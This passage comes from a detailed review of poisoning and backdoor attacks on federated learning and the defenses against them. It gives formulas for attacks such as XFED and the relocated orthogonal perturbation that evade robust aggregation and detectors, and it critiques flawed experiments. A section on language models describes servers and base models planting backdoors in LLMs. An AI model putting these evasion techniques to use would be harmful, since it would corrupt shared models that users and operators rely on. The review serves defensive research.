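Mouri and colleagues had much less success with PoisonedFL. On purchase records with 10,000 clients, it lowered accuracy by 62 points under the trimmed mean and 41 under Multi-Krum, but only by about four under FLAME and FLTrust, which compares each update with one that the server computes from a small clean dataset. Xie and colleagues report a loss of at least 16 points under both FLAME and FLTrust on the same purchase records. Mouri and colleagues say the attack is very sensitive to its settings, which may explain the disagreement, but they were also testing it as a rival to their own attack.

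### XFED: malicious clients that never communicate

In all the attacks described so far that use several malicious clients, the clients agree on what to send, or at least on a common trigger. Mouri and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because a network that coordinates thousands of infected phones is expensive to run and easy to detect. In their attack, XFED, the malware on each phone works alone.

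Each malicious client $k$ first trains honestly on its own data to get an update $\Delta_k$. It then moves this update backwards by a distance $\mu$:

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}}=\Delta_k-\mu\,\frac{\Delta_k}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}$$

If the honest update has a length of 1.0 and $\mu$ is 1.5, the client sends an update of length 0.5 in the opposite direction. This resembles inner-product manipulation, except that the client reverses its own update instead of the honest average. The malicious updates still point in roughly the same direction as one another, because honest updates tend to share a direction.

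To choose $\mu$, the client records how the shared model changed in recent rounds. It assumes these changes are about as large as the differences between honest updates. For each parameter, it takes the median change and adds a multiple of the median deviation from it. The length of the resulting vector is $\mu$. Medians keep an unusual round from distorting the estimate. If a parameter changed by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, the median is still 0.2 and the median deviation is 0.1.

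With 20% malicious clients on handwritten digits, XFED lowered accuracy by 79 points under FLAME, 15 under the trimmed mean and about 12 under the median and Multi-Krum. FLTrust limited the drop to 7 points. With only 5% malicious clients, the attack broke FLAME and four other defenses, whereas the rival attacks needed 20% to be similarly effective. In a test with 10,000 clients, accuracy fell by 22 points with 5% malicious clients and by 73 with 20% under SignGuard, which groups updates by their share of positive and negative entries.

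XFED relies on the server sending each new model to every client, as Mouri and colleagues describe, but this may not hold for phones. In a large deployment, only the selected clients receive the model. If the server samples 1% of the clients per round, as in the test with 10,000, an isolated phone would receive a model about once in 100 rounds. It couldn't measure the change from one round to the next unless the malicious clients shared what they had received, and XFED is supposed to avoid such communication.

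### Do these attacks answer the objection?

PoisonedFL and XFED answer the objection that attackers know too little, but Shejwalkar and colleagues object to the number of malicious clients assumed. Their own attackers already knew the aggregation rule, and simple defenses still held. The main results for PoisonedFL and XFED use malicious-client shares of 17% and 20%. Even the 5% share with which XFED succeeds is 500 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for tampered updates.

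Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that plain averaging is enough. Their tests start at 1% malicious clients, so they do not cover the claim about 0.01%.

Pushing in the same direction every round doesn't make up for a tiny share of attackers either. If the server again uses the median, honest updates have a standard deviation of 0.14, and nothing pulls the parameter back, attackers who make up 17% of every round could move a parameter by about 35 over 1,000 rounds. With an average share of 0.01%, they could move it by about 0.02.

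PoisonedFL challenges the cost estimate because fake clients are far cheaper than real phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator can keep fake accounts out, and argue that an operator who can't should fix that before using federated learning. Whether an attacker could reach 17% with fake clients therefore depends on how well the operator verifies its clients.

XFED's malware has to infect real phones, and 5% of a million clients is 50,000 phones. Without communication, the phones take fewer resources to operate and are harder to detect, but they are no easier to infect. Mouri and colleagues cite real malware campaigns, but their keyboard-app scenario is hypothetical.

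An attacker with a given budget can also compromise only a certain number of devices, and the share they make up depends on the size of the deployment. A thousand infected phones are 0.0001% of a billion clients but 5% of 20,000. Results at 5% may therefore matter for a small deployment even if no attacker could reach that share in a large one.

In a system of 20 hospitals, one malicious client is 5% of the members. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider tampered updates unlikely in such systems, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. Mouri and colleagues agree that breaching several such organisations would be extremely difficult, although most of their experiments simulate small systems in which 20% of the members are malicious. One dishonest hospital is easier to imagine than the four that would make up 20%, and Fenaux and colleagues' full-information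 attack on Krum needed only one malicious client.

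## How reliable are the published experiments?

Nearly all the results so far come from simulations that researchers wrote and ran themselves, often to show that their own attack or defense works. A mistake in the code, an easy dataset or a convenient measure of success can change the outcome. Some of these problems make attacks look stronger than they are, and others do the same for defenses.

### Errors in the attack code

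When Dao and colleagues built their benchmark, they found errors in the published versions of three attacks. One of these, A3FL, fits its trigger to the shared model. Its code kept pixel values in triggered pictures between −2 and 2, but they say the correct range is 0 to 1. The wider range makes a trigger more powerful because it allows pixels brighter or darker than any in a real picture. For example, if a neuron multiplies a pixel by 3, a pixel value of 2 adds 6 to its output, while the brightest real pixel adds only 3. The attack became much weaker once they corrected the range.

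They don't give success rates before and after the correction, so how much the error affected the results is unknown. It may not be an error, depending on how the code prepares its images. Many programs subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation. With an average of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.25, black becomes −1.96 and white becomes 2.04, so limits of −2 and 2 would be about right. Even if it is an error, it can't explain all of A3FL's success, because the attack still did very well on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark, presumably with the corrected code. The original paper's 99.75% success rate with a single malicious client is the result most in doubt.

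The second error is in the code for 3DFed, a 2023 attack that disguises malicious updates with noise and decoy models. The code included a version of DeepSight, a defense that the attack was supposed to beat. DeepSight examines what each client's model has learned and groups similar models together, but this version miscalculated the distances between groups, which made it much worse at detecting malicious updates. 3DFed's results against it are therefore weak evidence that the attack beats the real defense.

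Neurotoxin, which uses a mask to avoid the parameters that honest clients change most, trained and tested its backdoor on the same data. A model can memorize individual training examples, so this test may overstate how well the trigger works on new inputs. The comparison with and without the mask is less affected, since both versions had the same advantage. Neurotoxin's backdoor is also meant to make the model misclassify one particular class as another, while those in most other papers are meant to make it classify inputs from every class as the attacker's chosen class, so the success rates aren't directly comparable.

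A more common mistake is to add the trigger after preprocessing the image. A real attacker can usually change only the original image.

The benchmark's reported results are also inconsistent in places. The success rate of edge-case backdoors under Multi-Krum is below 20% in the text but 35.4% in the table. The text also describes detection of optimized triggers as close to random for every method, although Multi-Krum caught more than 80% of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10.

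### Six pitfalls in tests of defenses

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers on defenses and found six questionable choices in their experiments. They then tested the effect of each choice on up to three defenses: the trimmed mean, FLDetector, which looks for clients that behave inconsistently, and FedRecover, which tries to repair a model after an attack. All the attacks were untargeted, and 20% of clients were malicious except in tests that varied that share.

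| Choice | Share of the 50 papers | Example of its effect |
|---|---:|---|
| Handwritten digits as the test data | about 30% | Under the trimmed mean, an attack did almost no damage on digits but cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 50% |
| Clients with similar data | about 50% | Under attack, the trimmed mean's accuracy on clothing pictures fell from 80% to 59% as clients' data became more different |
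| One gradient per client and round | about 40% | An attack cut accuracy on digits from 96% to 81% with single gradients, but only from 98% to 96% with longer local training |
| No test with a very large number of clients | 76% | In a system with over 300,000 clients, an attack had no effect on plain averaging when under 2% were malicious |
| Simple attacks, such as swapped labels | about 40% | An attack designed for FLDetector hid at least some malicious clients in 30 of 32 set-ups |
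| No separate results for individual clients | 96% | Under attack, most clients had lower accuracy than the overall figure for the shared model |

Easy data, similar clients and weak attacks make a defense look better than it is, while single gradients and a large malicious share in a small system make attacks look more dangerous. With single gradients, the model needs far more rounds to learn the task (about 2,000 rather than 50 in the digits example), which gives the attacker more time.

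Even experiments that share the label "non-IID" can distribute data very differently. Fang and colleagues divide clients into groups and give each group extra examples of one class. Clients in the same group still have similar data, and every client has about the same number of examples. Another common method draws a separate mixture of classes for each client from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how uneven the mixtures are. The number of examples per client then varies too, as it does in real federated datasets. As the data became more uneven, the trimmed mean's accuracy under attack fell from 84% to 75% with the first method and from 80% to 59% with the second. Without an attack, accuracy was at least 84% with both methods.

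Changing the dataset can reverse a conclusion, as it did for FLDetector. On pictures of digits and clothing, FLDetector found every malicious client and flagged no honest ones, even when Khan and colleagues added noise to the pictures or labels. It found none of the malicious clients on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwriting from many people. Honest updates differ more on FEMNIST, so malicious ones are easier to hide.

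Khan and colleagues also designed an attack for FLDetector. The server predicts each client's next update from its previous one and from the change in the shared model, then looks for clients whose updates are far from the prediction. The attacker makes the same prediction $\hat\Delta$ and adds a harmful vector $p$, scaled to the average prediction error $R$:

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}}=\hat\Delta+R\,\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert}$$

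If three clients' updates are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 away from their predictions, the attacker moves its update 1.0 away from its own prediction, so its error matches a typical client's. With 20% malicious clients and ordinary local training, FLDetector missed all of them on digits and clothing pictures and two thirds of them on CIFAR-10. It also missed all of them on FEMNIST, but it had done so there even without this attack.

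These figures measure only detection errors. The evidence on damage to the model comes from a separate test of FedRecover on FEMNIST, in which Khan and colleagues set the error rates by hand. When the server missed 30% of malicious clients and wrongly removed 30% of honest ones, accuracy recovered to only 67%, compared with 82% without an attack.

FedRecover saves work by estimating most of the clients' updates from stored records. In one test it reached about 76% accuracy, while removing the malicious clients and retraining from scratch with the same amount of communication reached about 80%. An experiment that compares a repair method only with the damaged model would not show this difference.

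The test with over 300,000 clients used text from the programming site Stack Overflow. It supports the view that attacks are harder in very large systems, but the 2% threshold doesn't apply to every task. In the earlier study by Shejwalkar and colleagues, plain averaging lost accuracy on three other datasets when only 0.01% of clients were malicious.

### How the choice of metric changes the ranking

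A backdoor's success rate can rise and fall many times during training, so researchers have to choose which part of the run to report. Dao and colleagues report the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack, the peak over the whole run, and the lifespan after the attack ends, again with a threshold of 50%. The table shows how much these measures can differ on CIFAR-10. Success rates are in percent, and the maximum lifespan is about 300 rounds.

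| Attack and server's rule | Last 30 rounds | Peak | Lifespan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed trigger, plain averaging | 58.2 | 70.5 | 263 |
| Fixed trigger, median | 59.5 | 90.9 | 6 |
| Edge-case, plain averaging | 46.6 | 50.5 | 0 |
| Edge-case, robust learning rate | 2.8 | 100.0 | 133 |

The median and plain averaging look equally good against the fixed trigger when judged by the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds. The median is clearly worse by peak success rate but much better by the backdoor's lifespan, because the backdoor disappears within six rounds of the attack's end. The success rate during the attack matters most if people use the model while the attack is under way, whereas lifespan matters more if the operator releases the model only after many rounds without attackers. However, the operator may not know when the attack has stopped.

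Against edge-case backdoors, the robust learning rate defense is worse than no defense by two of the three measures. It seems excellent if a paper reports only the third, which covers the last 30 rounds. The success rate averaged 2.8% at the end of the attack and then exceeded 50% for 133 rounds, so the model must have swung widely between rounds.

The 50% threshold can be misleading too. Under plain averaging, the edge-case backdoor succeeded 46.6% of the time at the end of the attack but had a lifespan of zero. A backdoor that worked on 49% of triggered inputs for 300 rounds would also have a lifespan of zero. One that worked on 60% for ten rounds and then vanished would have a lifespan of ten.

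A higher server learning rate let the fixed trigger take hold faster, but the model also forgot it faster after the attack. Whether a high or low rate looks safer therefore depends on whether a researcher reports only the backdoor's success during the attack or only its durability afterward.

Detection rates can mislead in a similar way. BackdoorIndicator, a defense that tests updates with unusual inputs, caught 99.3% of the malicious updates from the IBA attack, but only 13.5% of the updates it flagged were malicious, and the backdoor still succeeded 100% of the time. In rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of all updates were malicious, so a server that flagged every update would have scored slightly better on both detection measures.

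### Attacks designed but not tested

Fenaux and colleagues claim in their introduction that their 13 adaptive attacks break all 13 defenses with at most four malicious clients out of 20. They tested only seven of the attacks, so the claim is a prediction for the other six defenses.

This prediction is more convincing for some defenses than for others. One untested defense combines Krum with FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of clients that send similar updates. Adding FoolsGold probably wouldn't help much, because a single malicious client was enough to break Krum, and no other malicious client would be sending similar updates.

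Another untested defense combines fine-tuning with pruning. Fenaux and colleagues broke a form of fine-tuning by making the malicious updates larger, but this doesn't show that the backdoor would also survive pruning. Pruning removes particular neurons, and a backdoor planted with larger updates may still depend on them.

For the remaining four, the outlier detectors MARS, MASA, BART-FL and AlignIns, it isn't clear that an update can pass every check and still contain a working backdoor. AlignIns, for example, compares the signs of an update's largest parameters with those of other clients. The proposed attack trains these parameters on clean data and puts the backdoor in the rest, which must all be smaller. The whole update must also be no longer than the median honest one and point in an acceptable direction. Each condition restricts the backdoor further, and only an experiment can show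 whether it would still work. To get past MASA, the attacker has to use its own data to imitate a test that the server runs on private data.

The results of the seven experiments also depend on the attack success rate at which a defense counts as broken. Fenaux and colleagues count FLAME as broken because two malicious clients reached a success rate of 55.6%, averaged over three runs, but they count a combined defense with a rate of 35.5% as undefeated. Both verdicts fit a 50% threshold, which they use explicitly elsewhere in the paper. Breaking FLAME would have taken more than two clients with a 60% threshold, and the combined defense would have failed with a 30% threshold.

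### Small pictures and few clients

Most experiments on federated backdoors use small images and few clients. Fenaux and colleagues simulated only 20 clients. Li and colleagues' tests of their reinforcement-learning backdoor and the main tests of HiDRA used 100 clients with similar data. Dao and colleagues covered more kinds of data but limited their models to fewer than 20 million parameters and each client to at most 500 examples.

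Results from one small dataset often don't carry over to another. In the benchmark, Multi-Krum caught 83% of the malicious updates with a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, while DeepSight caught 10%. On FEMNIST, Multi-Krum caught 26% and DeepSight 94%. Testing on only one of these datasets would have led to the wrong choice of detector for the other.

Research on vertical federated learning has the same problem. There, organizations hold different information about the same people, such as health records and insurance claims, so the attacks work differently. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine published attacks in one common set-up. Earlier papers often reported success rates above 80% on CIFAR-10, but only two of the nine attacks exceeded 80% in the new tests, and three stayed below 30%. On five more realistic datasets,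 the success rate of one attack ranged from 7% to 99%. The lower figures aren't necessarily the correct ones, because the settings of a common set-up may not suit every attack, but they show how much the original results depended on the set-up.

### Language models

Evidence on language models is much thinner. Dao and colleagues tested model replacement on two small models, a next-word predictor trained on Reddit comments and a classifier that labels tweets as positive or negative. The attackers controlled 10% of the clients and poisoned all their training examples. The backdoor succeeded more than 95% of the time and stayed near that level for 200 rounds after the attack. Main-task performance dropped at first and then largely recovered. The datasets had about 83,000 and 660,000 clients, so controlling 10% would mean compromising thousands of accounts in one case and tens of thousands in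 the other. The tests measured the attack's strength but did not compare defenses.

The clearest result on robust aggregation in a larger model comes from Lee and colleagues, whose filter stopped a fixed backdoor in BERT. Current chat models are far larger, with billions of parameters. *FedGraph* (2026) adapts existing data-poisoning attacks to federated fine-tuning of large language models, and still describes the backdoor threat there as underexplored.

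Some work on larger models concerns attackers that robust aggregation can't stop. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tests a malicious server on question-answering models with about eight billion parameters, including LLaMA-3.1-8B. The server reconstructs examples from the clients' gradients, uses other language models to turn them into poisoned training data, and trains a backdoor into the shared model. On ordinary questions, answer quality was almost the same as without the attack. The survey *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) describes another attack, which hides the backdoor in the base model before the clients fine-tune it, so no client has to send a malicious update.

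Results from small image models may not apply to fine-tuning, even when the attackers are clients. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method, clients leave the original model unchanged and, for each large matrix, train two thin matrices whose product is added to it. If the large matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin ones have width 8, clients train about 66,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million, so an error bound that grows with the square root of the number of parameters would be 16 times smaller.

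With LoRA, the server may average the two thin matrices separately, which doesn't give the average of their products. Suppose each matrix is a single number, and one client has 1 and 3 while another has 3 and 1. Both products are 3, but averaging the factors first gives $2\times2=4$. A rule that limits the bias of each factor therefore doesn't put the same limit on the change to the model. LoRA could make robust aggregation easier or harder, and experiments on image networks whose weights are all trained can't show which.

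## Which defenses have held against adaptive attackers?

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a server that treats every round separately can't fully stop attackers who repeat the same small push. Their 2020 defense therefore has both the clients and the server use information from earlier rounds. It did well against the attacks they tried. Two years later, an attack designed for it left accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 50% in settings where older attacks had left it above 80%.

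### Momentum and centered clipping

Under this defense, each client sends its momentum, the running average of its gradients mentioned earlier:

$$m_{k,t}=(1-\beta)\,g_{k,t}+\beta\,m_{k,t-1}$$

Here $g_{k,t}$ is client $k$'s gradient in round $t$, and $\beta$ sets how many recent gradients the average covers, roughly ten at $\beta=0.9$ and a hundred at $\beta=0.99$.

In the earlier example, honest values had a standard deviation of 0.14, and the attacker's value was 0.15 below their average, or about one standard deviation. If the noise is independent from round to round, momentum reduces the standard deviation to about 0.03 at $\beta=0.9$ and 0.01 at $\beta=0.99$. The attacker's constant shift is still 0.15, which is now between four and five standard deviations at $\beta=0.9$ and about 15 at $\beta=0.99$.

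The server combines the momentum vectors by centered clipping. Ordinary norm clipping limits how far each vector is from zero, while centered clipping limits how far it is from the previous round's aggregate $v_{t-1}$:

$$v_t=v_{t-1}+\frac1N\sum_k\,(m_{k,t}-v_{t-1})\,\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_{k,t}-v_{t-1}\rVert}\Big)$$

Suppose the previous aggregate was 1.0 and the radius $\tau$ is 0.5. Five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and an attacker sends −100. The server leaves the honest values unchanged, clips the attacker's value to 0.5, and averages all six to get 0.92. Clipping around zero gave at best about 0.63 in the same example. Each of the $N$ clients can move the result by at most $\tau/N$ from the previous aggregate. The method is also compatible with secure aggregation.

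With momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared length of the gradient over $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\Big(\frac1N+\delta\Big)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an honest gradient and $\delta$ is the malicious share. Four times as many rounds halve this bound. The theorem assumes that honest clients have similar data. For centered clipping, the proof also requires that at most 10% of clients are malicious. At 10% it allows an error of up to 20 times the typical distance between two honest updates, though Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to tighten the constants.

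The CIFAR-10 experiments on centered clipping used 25 clients, of which five were malicious in most tests and 11 in the tests of inner-product manipulation. Centered clipping did best in almost every comparison, and under *A Little Is Enough* and inner-product manipulation its accuracy was very close to that of training without attackers. However, both attacks are older than the defense and are not adapted to the point around which the server clips.

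### An attack that starts from the previous aggregate

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) argues that centered clipping had done well partly because those attacks used the wrong reference point. The attackers added their perturbation to the current honest average, while the server measured distances from the previous aggregate.

Suppose the honest average is 3 away from the previous aggregate, the attacker adds a push of length 1 at right angles to that, and the clipping radius is 1. The attacker's vector is 3.16 from the previous aggregate. Clipping shortens it to length 1, with a component of 0.95 towards the honest average and only 0.32 in the direction of the attack. If the attacker adds the push to the previous aggregate instead, the server accepts all of it.

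The attacker can calculate the previous aggregate from the shared model. If a parameter fell from 2.0 to 1.9 and the learning rate is 0.1, the aggregate for that parameter was 1.0.

Centered clipping also ignores direction, so the attacker is free to choose one. Özfatura and colleagues use a direction at right angles to a reference vector, which can be the previous aggregate, the current honest average or a mixture of the two. The attacker takes a fixed vector $p$ and removes the part of it that lies along the reference $r$:

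$$p_\perp=p-\frac{\langle p,r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$$

If $p$ is (1, 1) and $r$ is (3, 1), the result is (−0.2, 0.6). Momentum makes the reference change slowly, so the attack direction stays nearly the same from round to round. The defense thus helps the attackers stay consistent, which was the main idea behind PoisonedFL. In a small test by Özfatura and colleagues, training under the trimmed mean converged normally when they reversed the sign of *A Little Is Enough* every round, which suggests that consistency is important.

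Clipping can also weaken the honest clients' correction of an attack. Suppose five of 25 clients are malicious and each sends the previous aggregate plus a sideways push of 1, equal to the clipping radius. The aggregate moves sideways by 0.2 in the first round, and the attackers push again from there in the next. If the honest vectors are within the radius, their correction grows with the shift, which stops at 0.25. But if noise keeps each honest vector about 4 away from the previous aggregate, the server shortens every honest correction to about a quarter of its length, and the shift can grow to about 1.

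The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when five of 25 clients are malicious and all clients have similar data. Centered clipping uses a radius of 1. The last column shows the new attack, which the paper calls relocated orthogonal perturbation.

| Rule | Momentum $\beta$ | *A Little Is Enough* | Inner-product manipulation | New attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Centered clipping | 0 | 36.9 | 68.3 | 22.8 |
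| Centered clipping | 0.9 | 80.1 | 86.3 | 46.2 |
| Centered clipping | 0.99 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 48.9 |
| Geometric median | 0.99 | 72.3 | 67.9 | 52.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.99 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 65.9 |

Momentum still more than doubled accuracy under centered clipping. Centered clipping did worse than the trimmed mean against the new attack, which is consistent with the attack being designed around centered clipping's reference point.

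Fewer attackers did much less damage. When clients had similar data, momentum protected the model against one malicious client out of 25. Accuracy under centered clipping was about 85% with momentum, close to its accuracy under the other attacks, and 60.4% without it. With three malicious clients, accuracy was 71.6% at $\beta=0.9$ and 65.9% at $\beta=0.99$. With non-IID data, one attacker still cut accuracy to 75.2% at $\beta=0.99$, while other attacks left it at about 84%.

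How well the defense holds also depends on the task. On non-IID handwritten digits, accuracy under the new attack was 97.7% at $\beta=0.99$, so a test on digits alone would have made the defense look safe. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 19.2% under the new attack and 59.0% under *A Little Is Enough*.

These attackers knew the honest updates, but they may not have needed to. Özfatura and colleagues found that using only the previous aggregate as the reference was also quite effective. Their set-up also favoured the attackers because all 25 clients took part in every round and sent one gradient at a time, so training took 6,250 rounds and small pushes had a long time to build up.

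### Hiding the reference point

Özfatura and colleagues also propose a fix, sequential centered clipping, which makes the reference point harder to predict. The server sorts the clients by how closely their vectors align with the previous aggregate and clusters similar ones. It then draws one client at random from each cluster to form a small group, and repeats this until every client is in a group. The previous aggregate serves as the first reference. The server averages each group in turn, clips that average around the current reference, and uses the result as the reference for the next group.

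With 25 clients in groups of up to three, the server does this nine times. Attackers who all send the same vector should land in the same cluster, so the random draw tends to put them in different groups. They also don't know which reference the server will use for each group. On CIFAR-10 with $\beta=0.9$, accuracy was close to that of training without an attack.

These tests used existing attacks and the one designed for the original rule, but none designed for the repaired rule. An attacker who knows the new procedure can still calculate the first reference, which is the previous aggregate, and each later reference is at most $\tau$ away from the one before. A single oversized vector can also dominate its group's average and so control a whole step of length $\tau$, while under the original rule it could move the result by only $\tau/25$. Later groups may undo the damage, unless the attacker's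 group comes last. Clipping individual vectors before averaging them could prevent this. Özfatura and colleagues mention a version with double clipping, but they say it does no better than the original rule against the other attacks.

Hiding other information could also make adaptation harder. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) use cryptographic proofs that let outsiders check whether the server followed its own filtering rule. The proofs don't reveal which updates the server rejected, or how many. The researchers argue that this gives adaptive attackers less feedback for placing updates just inside the threshold. But attackers still receive the shared model, and PoisonedFL's attackers can tell from the model alone whether the server is accepting their updates. The reported average accuracy loss of under 4% comes from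 tests with representative attacks, so it is weak evidence of how well the filter would work against an attacker who designs updates for it.

### A filter followed by fine-tuning

Fenaux and colleagues make the strongest claim that a defense has held, having tested theirs against attackers who see every honest update. Their defense, Hammer and Anvil, applies their theory of deviations by using a filter or robust aggregation rule and then fine-tuning on clean data.

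The fine-tuning step adapts super-fine-tuning, a method from centralized training that starts with a very high learning rate to remove the backdoor. In federated models, this often made the gradients explode and destroyed the weights, so Fenaux and colleagues cap the length of each gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient of length 50 would move the model by 5, but a cap of 1 reduces that to 0.1. The best cap depended mostly on the number of clean examples and did not need to be changed for each filter.

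The table compares each filter or rule on CIFAR-10, alone and combined with fine-tuning, for 20 clients that hold similar data. A defense counts as broken when the attack success rate exceeds 50%. The last two columns give percentages for the combination, with eight malicious clients where it held and otherwise with the smallest number that broke it.

| Filter or rule | Malicious clients needed without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy |
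|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9 | 76.0 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5 | 79.6 |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9 | 83.5 |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 84.7 | 79.1 |
| Median-of-means, repeated | 2 | 2 | 94.3 | 81.2 |

The improvement for Krum is large. A single attacker can still get past it, but only with an update close to the honest average, and fine-tuning apparently removes most of the resulting backdoor.

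Norm clipping and median-of-means only limit the effect of each update, so attackers always have some effect, and they can repeat the attack every round until the backdoor is too strong for fine-tuning to remove. Fine-tuning raised the number of attackers needed against norm clipping from one to four but did not change the number needed against median-of-means.

Fenaux and colleagues tested the three successful combinations further, with up to eight malicious clients in each test. The next table gives attack success rates in percent. The fixed attacks are an ordinary fixed trigger, DBA, Neurotoxin and model replacement.

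| Filter combined with fine-tuning | Adaptive, non-IID CIFAR-10 | Adaptive, handwritten digits | Fixed attacks, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FLAME | 12.6 | 21.8 | 3.2–3.9 |
| Krum | 19.9 | 11.7 | 3.6–21.7 |
| Multi-Metrics | 37.9 | 37.1 | 3.1–3.8 |

Non-IID data made little difference to the success rates, although main-task accuracy fell to between 70% and 74%. All the fixed attacks failed except model replacement, which still succeeded on about a fifth of triggered inputs when the filter was Krum. Adaptive attackers did better than the fixed attacks in nearly every case, so testing the combinations against fixed attacks alone would have made them look much safer than they are.

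### What "undefeated" leaves open

The 50% threshold favours the three combinations. With Multi-Metrics, more than a third of triggered inputs still received the attacker's label in each of the three adaptive tests. With a 20% threshold, no combination would have passed all three tests, because FLAME exceeded 20% on digits and Krum exceeded it on CIFAR-10 with similar data. An attacker who can try a trigger several times, or needs it to work only once, may be satisfied with a success rate far below 50%.

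The server can't measure the attack success rate, so it has to decide when to stop fine-tuning without it. Fenaux and colleagues recommend the epoch (one pass through the clean data) with the highest main-task accuracy. They compared it with the most accurate epoch at which the attack success rate was below 50%, and the two were always the same. They must be the same whenever the success rate is below 50% at the most accurate epoch, so the check adds little to the main result.

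Fine-tuning can also lower accuracy. With eight malicious clients, it reduced main-task accuracy from 80.1% to 74.9% with FLAME and from 79.9% to 76.0% with Krum, but raised it by one point with Multi-Metrics. Norm clipping alone gave 86.3% accuracy, though the backdoor then succeeded almost every time. Fenaux and colleagues describe the loss from fine-tuning as minimal, but an operator may disagree if accuracy is seven to eleven points lower than with norm clipping.

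The defense also needs clean data. The experiments used 2,000 pictures, which is 4% of the training set and slightly less than the average client held. Using more helped only a little. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the clean data could come from public sources, users who agree to share some of theirs, or a trusted client. Their theory assumes that it has the same distribution as the honest clients' combined data. A trusted client's data could meet that assumption if all clients have similar data, but it may not represent the other clients' data in the non-IID case.

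Even representative clean data may not correct a backdoor on rare inputs, known as an edge-case backdoor. If the attacker's chosen kind of picture makes up one in 100,000 pictures, a clean set of 2,000 would usually contain none. Fine-tuning may also fail against optimized triggers, because some of them work on unpoisoned models, which have no backdoor to remove. The published attacks in these tests included neither edge-case backdoors nor optimized triggers.

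It is also unclear whether the adaptive attackers were as strong as they could be. Fenaux and colleagues see no need for a separate attack on the combination of the filter and fine-tuning, because they argue that an attack that is optimal against the filter is also optimal against the combination. They reason that an attacker wants the largest possible deviation to resist fine-tuning, and the best attack on the filter already uses the largest deviation that the filter accepts.

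This would follow if only the size of the deviation mattered. In the earlier two-parameter example, where $u$ is the weight of an ordinary feature and $v$ is the weight of a trigger feature, fine-tuning on clean data would leave $v$ unchanged, whatever its size. It would remove a backdoor in $u$, even one that had required a larger deviation. An attacker who knows that the server will fine-tune might therefore accept a smaller deviation in parameters that clean data hardly affects.

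Real networks separate the two functions less neatly. Neurotoxin, which avoids the parameters that honest clients change most, succeeded less than 4% of the time against each of the three combinations. But Neurotoxin doesn't adapt to a filter, and its updates may never have reached the fine-tuning step. A stronger test would let the attacker choose parameters that survive fine-tuning while keeping the update acceptable to the filter.

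The attacks may also not have been optimal against the filters themselves. The attack on Krum considers only updates on the line between the malicious and honest averages, and there may be better ones elsewhere. The attacks on FLAME and Multi-Metrics use gradient-based training with hand-chosen weights, which isn't guaranteed to find the best solution. The experiments therefore show that three combinations held against attacks by the combinations' own designers. These results somewhat support the conjecture that a combination can stop every backdoor, but they don't prove it.

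### Defenses designed for adaptive attackers

Torsten Krauß and Alexandra Dmitrienko published MESAS, an earlier defense aimed at adaptive attackers, in 2023. As Fenaux and colleagues describe it, the server calculates many measures from each client's update and discards the updates that look malicious. The attackers train on several objectives at once to try to plant the backdoor while keeping the measures in an acceptable range. Using many measures should make this harder, because improving one may worsen another. For example, if an attacker shortens an update to pass a length test, the backdoor may become too weak unless the attacker concentrates it in fewer parameters, which another measure could detect.

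The attackers in MESAS's threat model adapt without using the honest updates. Fenaux and colleagues expect that an attacker who sees those updates could defeat MESAS by the same method that defeats Multi-Metrics. They couldn't test this because MESAS's code isn't public. Their prediction is plausible, but MESAS uses more measures than the three in Multi-Metrics, and passing them all could be harder.

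*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses attackers who change their behaviour over time. Malicious clients decide in each round whether to behave honestly or attack, which lets them gain trust and keeps the number of malicious updates changing. The server projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most and looks for dense clusters there. At least two particular clients are known to be honest, and the server uses their updates to identify the honest cluster. It then trains a small model to generate artificial points near the edge of that cluster, which help reconnect honest updates that the clustering had left out as outliers.

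This protects against a changing number of attackers, but not necessarily against attackers who know the defense, since the threat model assumes that the aggregation rule is secret. Attackers who knew the rule might use decoys, as Choudhary and colleagues did against DnC. Two malicious clients could send extreme updates in different directions, so that the projection shows mainly those two directions, while the other malicious clients attack in a third.

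A server could also learn its defense, much as some attackers learn a policy by reinforcement learning. Li, Zheng and colleagues take this approach in their work on meta-Stackelberg games. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Here the server goes first, so it looks for the policy that does best after the attacker has adapted. In the "meta" version, the server prepares for a range of possible attacks and then adjusts its policy to the attack it faces.

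The result depends on which attacks the server trains against. In the earlier made-up example, a server trained only against the attack on the trimmed mean would choose Krum, because that attack causes damage of only 1 under Krum. A real attacker could then use the attack on Krum and cause damage of 10. A server trained against both attacks would choose the trimmed mean and limit the damage to 6. A learned defense could therefore fail against an attack that its simulator left out, just as the learned backdoor of Li and colleagues failed against a defense it had not been trained against.
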